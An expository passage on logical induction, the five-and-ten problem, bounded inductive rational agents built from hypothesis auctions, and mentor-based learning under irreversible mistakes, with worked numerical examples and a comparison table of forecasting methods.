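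This trader breaks the continuity rule because its orders jump at 40 and 60 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues fix this by having the trader buy gradually as the price falls from 45 to 40 cents and sell gradually as it rises from 55 to 60. A cycle still earns at least 10 cents. The trader must also never hold more than one share. Otherwise it might buy 10 shares in one cycle, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after, and its possible losses would grow without limit even though every cycle made a profit. The same argument works for any two price levels, so the price cannot swing between two levels forever.

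### What the limits are like

The limiting prices are coherent. Suppose the axioms prove that A and B are incompatible, but the limiting prices are 0.30 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.60 for "A or B". Once the proof has arrived and each price is within a cent of its limit, a trader can sell A and B and buy "A or B" every day. The payouts cancel in every world still consistent with what has been proved, so the trader gains at least 7 cents a day. No program can work out in general which day to start, but that day is a fixed number, so some efficient trader has it written into its program. The criterion covers every efficient trader, including this one, so it rules out these limiting prices.

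If the axioms neither prove nor refute φ, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this non-dogmatism. It holds for the same reason that the price of "every swan is white" stayed below 1. If the price of φ tended to 0, a trader could buy more and more shares with limited total spending, and the axioms would never rule out worlds where φ is true. The theorem restricts only the limit, so the price may be 0 on some days.

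A related theorem covers any infinite list of axioms that a program can generate and that is consistent with the market's existing axioms. The limiting probability that the first n axioms on the list are all true stays above some fixed positive number for every n. A reasoner that treated the axioms as independent and gave each a probability of one half would assign a probability of about 0.001 to the first ten all being true, and 0 to the whole list.

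This result makes the limiting prices strictly better, in one sense, than Solomonoff's mixture M. They give every string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that M gives it, but the reverse does not hold. One can code a complete theory as an endless string, with a 1 for each sentence it contains and a 0 for each it does not. The market gives a positive limiting probability to the set of strings that code complete, consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, while M gives that set probability 0. By the separation argument, no program prints such a string, and a program that uses random coin tosses, as M's does, prints one with probability 0.

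### Believing theorems before their proofs arrive

A coherent limit is a modest achievement, since Demski's sampling method has one too. Even a reasoner that assigned every sentence probability 0 until its proof appeared and 1 afterwards would converge to 1 on every theorem. The main theorems show that a logical inductor does better than wait for proofs. They concern the probability it assigns on day n to the nth sentence in a sequence, when that sentence's proof may still be far off.

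The central result is called provability induction. Suppose an efficient program can list the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, writing down φₙ in time polynomial in n. Then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. If the sentences are instead all refutable, the prices tend to 0.

For example, suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove that it does so on every input. For each input n, the record of the run proves the sentence "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2". The run may take far more than n days, but the sentence is quick to write, so the probability the inductor assigns to the nth sentence on day n tends to 1.

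The proof uses a patient version of the trader that buys low and sells high. When Pₙ(φₙ) is below 90 cents, the trader buys one share of φₙ and buys nothing else until the deductive process proves φₙ. Each purchase gains at least 10 cents and risks at most 90, so if the price were below 90 cents infinitely often, the trader would exploit the market. The same argument works for any level below a dollar. It also works however long the trader has to wait, so there is no limit to how far ahead of the deductive process the market can get. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who verified enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the rest.

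The theorem's pairing of sentence n with day n matters little, because the even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences each form an efficient list. The market therefore also learns to assign high probability to two new sentences a day. A further theorem ensures that it continues to assign them high probability on later days.

The market learns relations between sentences in the same way. Suppose an efficient program lists groups of seven sentences, and the axioms prove that exactly three in each group are true. On day n, the prices in the nth group add up to nearly 3, even if nobody can yet tell which three are true.

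Some of these results are easy to achieve one at a time. If an efficient program lists computer programs that all eventually stop, the price of "the nth program stops" tends to 1. A reasoner that answered "yes" to everything would match this but would fail on lists of programs that provably never stop, where the price must tend to 0. Some programs never stop, but the axioms cannot prove it. For these, the limiting price of "this program stops" is above 0, by non-dogmatism. But for any computable function f, the price on day n of "it stops within f(n) steps" tends to 0.

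Similarly, the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" tends to a limit strictly between 0 and 1, while the price of "no proof in Peano arithmetic of at most f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction" tends to 1. A reasoner that assumed every theory was consistent until someone found a contradiction in it could do as well here. But if an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, a logical inductor learns to assign a low price to the nth theory's consistency by day n, even if the shortest contradiction is much too long to find by then.

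### Near and distant digits of π

According to the abstract of the 2016 paper, a logical inductor assigns a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, if late digits are difficult to predict. But traders with polynomial time can predict these digits, because a program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n. The program can therefore list, for each n, whichever of "the nth digit is a 7" and "the nth digit is not a 7" is true. Every sentence on this list is a theorem, so its price on day n tends to 1, which means that for large n a logical inductor must learn the nth digit by day n.

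The paper's detailed example uses much more distant digits, at positions given by the Ackermann function. The function's first three values are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth has more digits than the observable universe has atoms. The sentences stay short because they contain the function's name instead of the written-out position. Nobody knows an efficient way to list the true answers, so provability induction doesn't apply.

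Another theorem covers such sequences. It uses weightings, which assign each sentence a number between 0 and 1 so that the total is infinite. A weighting can pick out a subsequence, such as the even-numbered sentences. An efficient trader must be able to compute it, and it may depend continuously on the prices. A sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, under every such weighting, the weighted fraction of true sentences tends to p. If an efficient program can list the sentences of such a sequence and the axioms settle each one, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p.

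Suppose the Ackermann digits are pseudorandom in this sense, so that a tenth of them are 7s in every subsequence a trader can pick out. If the price of "this digit is a 7" were below 8 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy on those days, with at most one unsettled share at a time. Its purchases define a weighting, so about a tenth of its shares pay out, and it gains at least 2 cents a share on average. After 10,000 shares it would be about $200 ahead. Selling at prices above 12 cents works in the same way, so the price must tend to 10 cents. (A sequence of theorems is pseudorandom with frequency 1, so provability induction is a special case.)

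| Claim priced on day n | Time needed to settle it | What the price on day n tends to |
|---|---|---|
| The nth decimal digit of 1/3 is a 3 | Almost none | 1 |
| The nth digit of π is a 7 | Polynomial in n | 1 if true, 0 if false |
| The digit of π at position 2ⁿ is a 7 | At least about 2ⁿ steps by known methods | 1/10, if the sequence is pseudorandom |
| The digit of π at the nth Ackermann position is a 7 | Out of reach after the third | 1/10, if the sequence is pseudorandom |

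In the last two rows, 10% is the price of each sentence until the deductive process settles it, after which the price goes to 0 or 1. The condition is also an assumption, since nobody has proved even that the ten digits are equally common in π.

A logical inductor must know the nth binary digit of π by day n. A complaint from 2026 calls this standard absurdly high, because an intelligent reasoner who has not calculated the digit should give it a probability of one half. The same objection came up with the digits of √2. The complaint describes the requirement for the nth digit correctly, but wrongly extends it to every computable sequence. The criterion covers only the sequences that an efficient program can list. If the question on day n is about the binary digit at position 2ⁿ, the price tends to one half, as the complaint asks, unless some efficient trader finds a pattern. The remaining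 objection is to how early a logical inductor must know the nth digit.

One suggested remedy is to protect the market only against traders with short programs. That would not help with the digits of π, because a short program can compute them.

### Calibration and bias

Suppose the market prices φₙ between 0.79 and 0.81 on infinitely many days n, and the axioms prove or disprove every sentence in the sequence. If the fraction of true sentences among those priced in that range converges, its limit is in the range. If the fraction doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to the range infinitely often.

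In the second case, a sensible forecaster's record can look very bad. Garrabrant and colleagues describe clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. All the sentences in a cluster have the same truth value, which depends on whether a distant digit of π is even. As with the repeated predictions about coins, one half is a sensible price for every sentence, but the latest cluster dominates the record.

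A more general version of the theorem about pseudorandom sequences shows that the prices still tend to one half here. This version uses only weightings that put a limited total weight on the sentences between a question and its answer, much as EvOp compares forecasters on a sparse set of questions. With these weightings, the large clusters count no more than the small ones.

A forecaster can also easily fake calibration, for example by assigning 80% to some claims it knows are true to improve its record at 80%. A theorem on bias makes this harder. It concerns the average of the price minus the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), under any weighting of the kind described above. If this average converges, it converges to 0, and otherwise it still comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. Suppose half of the even-numbered sentences and half of the odd-numbered ones are true, but the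 market prices the even-numbered ones at 0.6 and the odd-numbered ones at 0.4. The errors cancel overall, but a weighting that selects only the even-numbered sentences shows a bias of 0.1, so a logical inductor cannot keep pricing them this way.

The average is certain to converge to 0 if an efficient program can settle each sentence the weighting picks out before the market prices the next one. Mixtures and Hedge also do best in this case.

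### Prices about prices

The market also prices sentences about its own prices. Suppose the price of φₙ on day n is always about 0.4. Then the day-n price of the sentence "φₙ has a price between 0.3 and 0.5 on day n" tends to 1 as n grows. If the price of φₙ is always about 0.6 instead, the price of that sentence tends to 0. The theorem leaves a small margin at the edges of the range because continuous traders cannot react to arbitrarily small differences in price. This margin shrinks to zero over time.

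The hard case is the sentence χₙ, "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents", which showed earlier why traders must be continuous. If the day-n price were below 45 cents or above 55 cents on infinitely many days, a continuous trader could still profit by buying in the first case or selling in the second. The same holds for any other margin, so the day-n price tends to 50 cents as n grows, and any remaining gap is too small for a continuous trader to exploit. After day n, the deductive process can determine what the price was, and the price of χₙ then moves to $0 or $1.

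If the threshold is 80 cents, the price tends to 80 cents. By the theorem on bias, the fraction of these sentences that are true comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often. At that frequency, a trader that buys every day breaks even, because out of every five sentences, on average, it gains 20 cents on each of the four that are true and loses 80 cents on the one that is false.

The market's current prices also come to match its expected future prices. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, the expectation on day n is the average of the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n", ..., "X > (n − 1)/n". If f(n) is a later day that a program can compute in time polynomial in f(n), then the difference between Pₙ(φₙ) and the expectation on day n of φₙ's price on day f(n) tends to 0.

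Again, a trader could profit if this failed. Suppose φₙ costs 40 cents today, but the expectation of its later price is 60 cents. A trader buys φₙ for 40 cents and sells 1/n of a share in each sentence about the later price, collecting 60 cents. On day f(n), it sells φₙ at the new price, whatever that is. It owes almost the same amount on the shares it sold, so it keeps about 20 cents. Christiano and his co-authors wanted heuristic estimators to satisfy a similar rule, called iterated estimation.

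A logical inductor also trusts its future prices. Roughly, even if φ costs 30 cents today, its price conditional on costing more than 95 cents later is at least about 95 cents. Without qualification, this would be false for some sentences. Let φ be "the price of φ on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If that price is exactly 50 cents, φ is false, so today's price for φ conditional on that is close to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore state the theorem with conditions that take effect gradually, as a trader's orders do. Conditional only on the later price being extremely close to 50 cents, today's price for φ is about 50 cents.

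### No deadline

In these theorems, "tends to" means that for each margin of error there is a day after which the prices stay within it. The theorems put no bound on how late that day is.

No program can compute a deadline for every theorem's price to settle near 1. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence φ and any margin, a deadline after which the price of φ stays within that margin of 1 if φ is a theorem. We could then find out whether any φ is a theorem by running two searches at once. One search is for a proof of φ. The other tries smaller and smaller margins, checking for a day after the deadline when the price is outside the margin, which would show that φ is not a theorem. If φ is not a theorem, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below 1, so such a day must exist for a small enough margin. One of the searches would therefore always succeed, and a program could decide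 which sentences are theorems, which is impossible. This argument does not rule out computable deadlines for narrower classes of sentences.

The algorithm of Garrabrant and his co-authors implies a limit on how many errors a given trader can profit from. Suppose the patient trader that buys theorems below 90 cents is tenth on the list. A budget of $1 covers its risks, so the copy with that budget can win at most $6,144. It gains at least 10 cents a share, so it can complete at most 61,440 purchases. If the nth proof arrives on day 2ⁿ, that many purchases could take until day 2 to the power of 61,440. While the trader waits for a proof, it also misses every error the market makes. Tenth place is optimistic, because if the list runs from short programs to long ones, a trader that needs 100 bits could be in place 10³⁰, and the limit on its winnings doubles with each place.

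A conditional price can also stay wrong when the errors in ordinary prices shrink to 0, because it is the ratio of two prices that may both be shrinking. Suppose that on day n the right price for B is 1/n and the right price for "A and B" is half that, so the right price for A given B is 0.5. If the market prices both B and "A and B" at 1/n, its error on "A and B" tends to 0, but its price for A given B is 1 every day. Early prices can even give a ratio above 1. In an example from the 2016 paper, "A and B" is priced at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, a ratio of 12, so the definition caps conditional prices at 1.

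If B is a single sentence that the axioms do not refute, its price has a positive limit, and prices conditional on B eventually behave well. Conditional prices can behave badly when the condition changes from day to day and its price tends to 0. This can happen if we try to handle the clusters by conditioning on all the earlier answers. The first n − 1 questions have 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations of answers, and if the answers are unpredictable, the price of every combination tends to 0.

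### Which traders each theorem needs

A market can have the simpler properties without withstanding every efficient trader. All its prices will converge if it withstands one trader that lists every sentence with every pair of price levels. This trader buys low and sells high on the first item in the list with half its money, on the second with a quarter, and so on. It risks less than a dollar in total, and its gains are unlimited if any price swings forever between two levels. A single trader can enforce non-dogmatism in the same way.

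Provability induction needs many more traders, because no single efficient trader can produce every efficiently computable list of theorems. Any one list needs only a trader that can produce it, but some lists take n² steps on day n, others n¹⁰⁰, and so on without end. The theorems on pseudorandom sequences and bias need many traders for the same reason. A stricter time limit on traders would make these theorems cover fewer patterns, but even a limit of n² steps would not answer the complaint about π, since the fastest known methods compute the first n digits in far fewer steps when n is large.

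*Inductive Coherence* sets an intermediate standard without using traders. Besides its rule about groups with exactly one true sentence, it requires the price of a contradiction to tend to 0. If an efficient program lists sentences that each provably imply the next, the price of the nth sentence on day n must also converge. These conditions guarantee coherence in the limit, and every logical inductor meets them. To price distant digits at 10%, a market must also resist exploitation by traders that bet on frequencies.

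### Can an asymptotic standard guide design?

Garrabrant and colleagues compare logical inductors to Solomonoff's mixture rather than to belief propagation. The mixture is no more practical than a logical inductor, but its basic method of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is common in statistics and machine learning. They hope logical induction will supply a similar pattern for reasoning about logical facts. They also expect it to replace the perfect reasoners that economists and game theorists assume. They think a reliable system, including an AI system that reasons about its own beliefs, is easier to design if its shortcuts can be related to an ideal method with known behaviour.

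Every finite record of forecasts is compatible with the logical induction criterion, so no test of a real program could show whether the program meets it. The comparison with Solomonoff is weaker on this point, because his mixture has a bound on its total loss and the criterion provides none. A forecaster whose loss goes far beyond Solomonoff's bound has clearly done worse than the ideal.

The defence is stronger for the methods used in the construction than for the criterion itself. A designer can have small programs look for inconsistencies in a combined forecast without requiring them to make their own forecasts, and can require them to react continuously to prices so that stable prices exist. Both ideas make sense over 1,000 days, and the designer can measure whether they reduce errors. But it is hard to see how the full algorithm reaches a particular price. In their 2017 summary, Garrabrant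 and colleagues concede that its way of updating beliefs is "not very transparent" and that a more principled account of the individual steps may be possible.

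## Choosing actions without a correct model

A market can learn from any sentence that the deductive process settles, whatever price it gave that sentence before. An agent that acts gets less information, because it sees only the reward of the option it takes. Someone who thinks a restaurant is bad and never eats there won't find out that the food has improved, however accurate their forecasts about the places where they do eat. Forecasts about one's own actions cause a further problem, because they can help bring about the actions they predict.

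### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows both difficulties in a simple choice. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take a $5 note or a $10 note. If it knows its own program well enough to be sure that it will take the $5, the probability that it takes the $10 is 0. Its expected payoff given that it takes the $10 is then 0/0, so the probability axioms allow any value, including $0, which would make taking the $5 look right.

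In one version, the agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if the agent takes the $5 it gets x, and if it takes the $10 it gets y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0. If P has a proof, the agent will find it and take the $5. P is then true, because the agent gets $5, and a conditional about taking the $10 is true when the agent doesn't take it. The axioms therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true. By a theorem of Martin Löb, axioms that prove this about a sentence also prove the sentence itself. So P is provable, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5, which means that giving it more time does not help.

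*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) points out that an agent that uses a logical inductor can fail in a similar way. Suppose the 5 gives a reward of 0.5 and the 10 gives a reward of 1. Each day the agent computes its expected reward conditional on each action and takes the action with the higher expected reward. A trader's influence on early prices depends on its place in the list of traders, and Garrabrant considers a construction in which one trader starts with most of the money. This trader makes conditional bets that keep the expected reward near 0.5 for the 5 and near 0 for the 10.

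Suppose a share in "the agent takes the 10" costs 4 cents and a share in "the agent takes the 10 and gets a reward of 1" costs 2 cents, so the conditional price is 0.5. The trader sells one share in the longer sentence and buys half a share in the shorter one, at no net cost. If the agent took the 10, the trader would owe a dollar and receive 50 cents. But the trader's orders push the conditional price towards 0, so the agent takes the 5. Both sentences are then false and the trader loses nothing.

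It can repeat this every day. A more accurate trader can't profit from the error, because bets in the other direction also yield nothing when the agent takes the 5. The market therefore satisfies the logical induction criterion even if the agent takes the 5 forever. A different ordering of the traders might avoid the failure, but the criterion doesn't require one.

### Forced exploration

One remedy is to make the agent take any action whose market probability is below a small threshold, such as 1%. The agent then takes the 10 often enough that the misleading bets lose money, and in the long run it takes the 5 on at most about 1% of days.

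An agent that is slightly unsure of what it will do can still misjudge its options. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always goes left and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly, but only because it would be malfunctioning.

Forced exploration can also mislead an agent if others predict its behaviour. In another example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. The interviewer would reject an applicant that routinely steals but can't foresee a theft that happens at random. Random thefts may therefore benefit the agent, although a policy of stealing would not.

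Garrabrant gives a numerical version. The agent receives the note it takes, plus $100 times the probability its own market assigns to it taking the $5 note. Suppose it takes the $5 note on 99% of days and gets $5 + $99 = $104. On the other days it explores by taking the $10 note and gets $10 + $99 = $109, because its market's probabilities don't predict when it will explore. The agent learns that the $10 note is worth $5 more and switches to it. Once it takes the $10 note on 99% of days, it usually gets only $10 + $1 = $11.

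### Promises and tests

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, set a standard for choice that never refers to the rewards of untaken options. In each round, an agent faces a finite list of options, estimates the reward it will get, picks an option and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It can draw on a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

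- **No overestimation.** For any margin above 0, the average of (estimate − reward) over all rounds so far eventually stays below that margin.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of (reward − promise) over these tests, and over the rounds in which it promises more than the agent's estimate, this record must fall without limit.

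An agent that always takes the $5 note and estimates 0.5 meets the first condition. But if one hypothesis recommends the $10 note and promises 1, its promise exceeds the agent's estimate in every round. Whenever the agent tests this hypothesis, the reward is exactly 1, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0, which breaks the second condition. To meet both conditions, the agent must raise its estimate to 1 in all but finitely many rounds. Since it may not overestimate, it must then take the $10 note in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

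The paper's main example involves digits that the agent can't compute in time. In round t, the agent can take a sure payment x, which varies by round, or bet on the binary digit of π at position 2ᵗ. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit. If the agent can't do better than chance at predicting the digit, the sensible policy is to bet when x is below one half and take the payment when x is above it.

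The ban on overestimation doesn't require this policy, since an agent could also obey the ban by always betting and alternating between estimates of 0 and 1. Hypotheses also put lower limits on the agent's estimate. If one recommends the sure payment and promises x, the reward always meets that promise, so the agent's estimate must be at least x in all but finitely many rounds. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the rounds in which the agent tests it are unrelated to the digits, the average reward is 0.5, and the record rises by about 10 over 1,000 tests. The agent's estimate must therefore also be at least 0.49 in all but finitely many rounds. Hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise this limit toward one half.

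The agent must now estimate at least the larger of x and one half, and its rewards must match its estimates on average. If x alternates between 0.3 and 0.8, it must earn an average of 0.65. Always taking the payment earns 0.55 and always betting earns 0.5, so the agent must bet when x is 0.3 and take the payment when x is 0.8, except in a vanishing fraction of rounds. It can reject a hypothesis that the bet earns 0.6, because the bet earns 0.1 less than that on average when tested.

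Comparing rules by average reward, without promises, would not work as well. Suppose one rule always picks the largest number available, and another picks the smallest number above one half. If the agent tests the first rule on a day when the options are 0.2 and 0.4, and the second on a day when they are 0.6 and 0.9, the first earns 0.4 and the second earns 0.6. The worse rule looks better because the agent tested it on a day with larger numbers. If rules make promises, the first can promise 0.4 on one day and 0.9 on the other, and the agent can check each promise against the options available that day.

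### The auction

Oesterheld and his co-authors construct a BRIA by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some money and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

Suppose hypothesis A recommends the $5 note and promises a reward of 0.9, while B recommends the $10 note and promises 1. A starts with 2 units of money and B with 0.3. A wins three rounds with bids of 0.9, but the $5 note yields a reward of only 0.5, so A loses 0.4 each time and is left with 0.8. It bids all of this, gets back 0.5, and from then on can only break even. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round. A spends its allowance on overbidding, while B saves until it can outbid A. B then pays everything it has, receives a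 reward of 1 and can bid 1 from then on, so the agent takes the $10 note.

The total allowance per round must shrink to 0, but each hypothesis must receive an unlimited amount over time. In the paper's example, hypothesis i gets 1/(t × i²) in each round t after round i. No hypothesis's balance can fall below 0, so the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance. The total allowance is about 10 over the first 1,000 rounds, or 0.01 a round, and this average keeps falling. Coverage holds because a hypothesis that promises more than the winning bid must have less money than it promised, and so less than 1. If this keeps happening while its allowances add up without limit, it must have lost an unlimited amount in tests.

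A BRIA needs only slightly more computation than its hypotheses. If every hypothesis needs on the order of t² steps in round t, the agent needs t² × q(t), where q can grow arbitrarily slowly because new hypotheses can be added arbitrarily rarely. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Oesterheld contrasted this with the slow price search in logical induction, since the auction only has to find the largest bid. But a BRIA can't be as fast as its hypotheses, because a hypothesis could then run the agent's own program, recommend an option that the agent doesn't take, and promise a reward of 1 without ever being tested.

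Learning is slow despite the low overhead. With the allowances above, the tenth hypothesis needs about 5 × 10²² rounds to accumulate half a unit. Larger allowances would let good hypotheses win sooner, but as Oesterheld said in the interview, they would also allow more tests of bad ones.

### Random rewards and games

If a fast program can identify an option that is sure to give a reward of at least some computable amount, a BRIA receives at least that much on average in the long run. A bookie therefore can't keep taking money from a BRIA that is free to decline bets. If the options have independent random rewards whose means a fast program can compute, then with probability 1 the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those means. The same bound holds when the rewards come from a fixed sequence, such as distant digits of π, if no rule as fast as the agent can pick out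 rounds where the average reward differs from the stated mean.

Oesterheld and colleagues also let two BRIAs play a game against each other repeatedly, each aiming to maximize only its payoff in the current round. For example, the game could be a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player nothing. Each player can guarantee itself 0.2 by defecting, and two BRIAs always average at least that much in the long run. The paper proves that for any joint pattern of play that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves, some pair of BRIAs converges to it or arbitrarily close to it, so two BRIAs can learn to cooperate.

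The proof uses agents designed to cooperate. For example, both agents cooperate in 90% of rounds and estimate a reward of 0.5. In the other rounds, one agent tests hypotheses that predict a reward above 0.5 while its opponent defects. The reward in these tests is at most 0.2, so the hypotheses' records fall without limit. This shows that the criterion permits cooperation, but two agents that run ordinary auctions might behave differently.

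In the interview, Oesterheld described a more natural case, in which an agent plays an exact copy of itself. The copies always make the same choice, so a hypothesis that recommends defection never earns more than 0.2. But if hypotheses can base their choices on something that differs between the two agents, such as a pixel in a camera image, one agent may defect while the other cooperates, and cooperation can break down. He was still unsure whether agents would cooperate without careful tuning.

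### Comparison with regret in bandit problems

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees only that option's reward. Regret here is the reward lost relative to the best expert. Measuring regret this way means assuming that each untaken option had a definite reward, which the learner would have received by taking it.

This assumption causes problems when rewards depend on predictions of the learner. In one of the paper's examples, the safe option always pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the learner's program chooses the safe option and 0 otherwise. A BRIA learns to take the safe option and earns 0.5 a round, the most a deterministic program can get. Its regret is also 0.5 a round, because the other option would have paid 1 if the prediction had stayed the same. A program that alternates between the options reduces its regret to 0.25 a round, but its average reward also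 falls to 0.25.

Learners can reduce their average regret to 0 by choosing at random, provided the environment can't predict the random choices. Oesterheld and his co-authors object that low regret may then require low rewards. Suppose a learner takes option 1 with probability p. Option 1 pays 0.25 + 0.5p, and option 2 pays 0.25p more than that. Always taking option 1 earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while always taking option 2 earns 0.25 with no regret. A BRIA learns to take option 1. The example is a version of Newcomb's problem, and decision theorists disagree about which choice is rational.

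When rewards don't depend on predictions of what the learner will do, regret is the more informative standard. Bandit algorithms have regret bounds for a finite number of rounds, whereas a BRIA's guarantee holds only in the long run. Regret bounds also compare the learner's earnings with what an expert would have earned, even if nobody could have promised that amount in advance. "A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" acknowledges that computers can usually randomise in ways an opponent can't predict, but it aims for an account of rationality that doesn't depend on this.

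### Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent can test a recommendation only by following it, whereas a market can try out an unproven trader with an order too small to move prices much. Because allowances never stop, the auction will also return to hypotheses that have failed before, unless other hypotheses keep promising more. Oesterheld acknowledged in the interview that the agent will occasionally act on such a hypothesis even if it is a complete disaster.

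Suppose one option permanently reduces all later rewards to 0, and a hypothesis that recommends it wins the auction. The agent might otherwise have received 0.8 a round. Its average estimate then falls to 0, and every hypothesis that keeps promising more fails its tests, so the agent meets both conditions of the criterion forever. Even a hypothesis that predicts this loss can't prevent it if the harmful option gives a high reward in the current round, because promises and rewards cover only that round.

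Hypotheses could instead promise the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. But a hypothesis with a 100-step plan would have to allow for a foolish bidder winning halfway through. Letting bidders buy whole plans creates another problem if rivals can force a sale. Suppose a plan pays 15 if a coin lands heads and 5 if it lands tails. It is worth 10 on average, but a rival can wait for heads and then buy the plan for just over 10. The first bidder gets about 10 after heads and 5 after tails, an average of 7.5, so it would lose on average if it bid the plan's full value.

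Agents that plan ahead face the same danger. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents whose behaviour approaches the best possible from their current position, in any environment that a program can simulate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that such an agent must keep trying everything, including every trap, in case it leads to high reward, and that once the agent is trapped it counts as optimal because no action would do any better.

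Cohen and colleagues prove that if no course of action keeps rewards near the maximum forever, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. The agent therefore either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, which for a capable agent would be a severe loss of capacity. Much work on learning to act avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can reach every state from every other, and so can recover from any mistake.

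Cohen and his co-authors propose an agent that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to 0. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the agent a mentor and the ability to transfer knowledge between similar situations. They prove that both regret and the number of requests for help can grow more slowly than the number of rounds, even when some mistakes are permanent. Both approaches need a mentor who can avoid the disasters that the agent doesn't know about.

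## Matching the method to the size of the environment

An agent that needs a mentor faces an environment too large for it to understand alone. An environment can be too large in four ways, and a method that works for one may fail for another. Suppose a forecaster has to estimate how likely a town is to flood tomorrow.

- There may be too many variables. The flood depends on thousands of drains, gates and streets, and no computer could store a table of all their combinations.
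- The true process may be missing from the list of hypotheses. The forecaster considers rain and tides, but the water comes from a dam upstream.
- The process may cost too much to run. The forecaster has the right equations but needs a week to solve them for tomorrow.
- The process may contain the forecaster or react to it. Residents close the flood gates when the forecast is bad, so the forecast affects the flood.

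| Method | Input needed | Cost | Guarantee | Holds at finite times? | Kinds of size it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | A graph and its tables | Up to exponential in the treewidth | Exact probabilities for the model | Yes | Many variables, if the treewidth is small |
| Mixture | Experts, initial weights, outcomes | Running every expert | Logarithmic regret of at most ln(1/w) | Yes | All four, but only as a comparison with its experts |
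| Solomonoff induction | The sequence so far | No program can compute it | Total loss of at most K ln 2 on a computable sequence | Yes, but not for its approximations | Any process that a program can run, at any cost |
| Hedge | Experts and their losses | Running every expert | Expected regret of at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8 | Yes | As for a mixture, if nothing can predict its random choices |
| Logical inductor | A growing list of revealed sentences | Computable but impractical | No efficient trader exploits its prices | No | All four, in the limit |
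| Bounded inductive agent (BRIA) | Options, rewards, hypotheses | Slightly more than its hypotheses | No overestimation on average, and coverage | No | All four, in the limit, if no mistake is permanent |

A Bayesian network offers the most because it gives the right probabilities, but only if the model is correct. The methods that tolerate all four kinds of size offer much less. For example, a mixture's regret bound holds even for floods that depend on the mixture's own forecasts, but it only compares the mixture with its experts on the outcomes that occurred.

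Suppose one expert always gives a flood a probability of 0.1 and another always gives it 0.9. Residents leave the gates open when the mixture's forecast is below one half and close them otherwise. The first forecast is 0.5, so the residents close the gates and the town stays dry. The first expert's weight rises to 0.9 and the next forecast is 0.18, so the residents leave the gates open and the town floods. The weights are then equal again, and the cycle repeats. After every second day, the mixture's regret to each expert is 0, but it loses 1.20 a day on average, while a forecaster that always gave a probability of one half would lose 0.69.

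### When the truth has to be on the list

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is one of the hypotheses being considered. Convergence to the truth usually requires this assumption, but a regret bound does not. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents both results for the same mixture of hypotheses. The mixture's regret to each hypothesis is at most ln(1/w), where w is that hypothesis's prior weight, whether or not any of the hypotheses generates the data. If one does, the mixture's forecasts also converge to that hypothesis's probabilities with probability 1. Otherwise, the forecasts may never come close to the truth.

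Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a mixture starts with equal weights on two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 30% and that it is 80%. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are about 6,200 to 1 in favour of 80%. The mixture's regret to the 80% hypothesis is always below ln 2, but almost all of the mixture's weight is now on that hypothesis, which is false. More tosses will generally increase that weight.

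The mixture may also never settle on one hypothesis. Suppose the coin is fair and the two hypotheses put the chance of heads at 1/3 and 2/3. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each tail halves them. If the odds start even, they reach 1,024 to 1 when heads are ten ahead. In an endless run of tosses, heads and tails each get ten ahead infinitely often, so the mixture keeps moving between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

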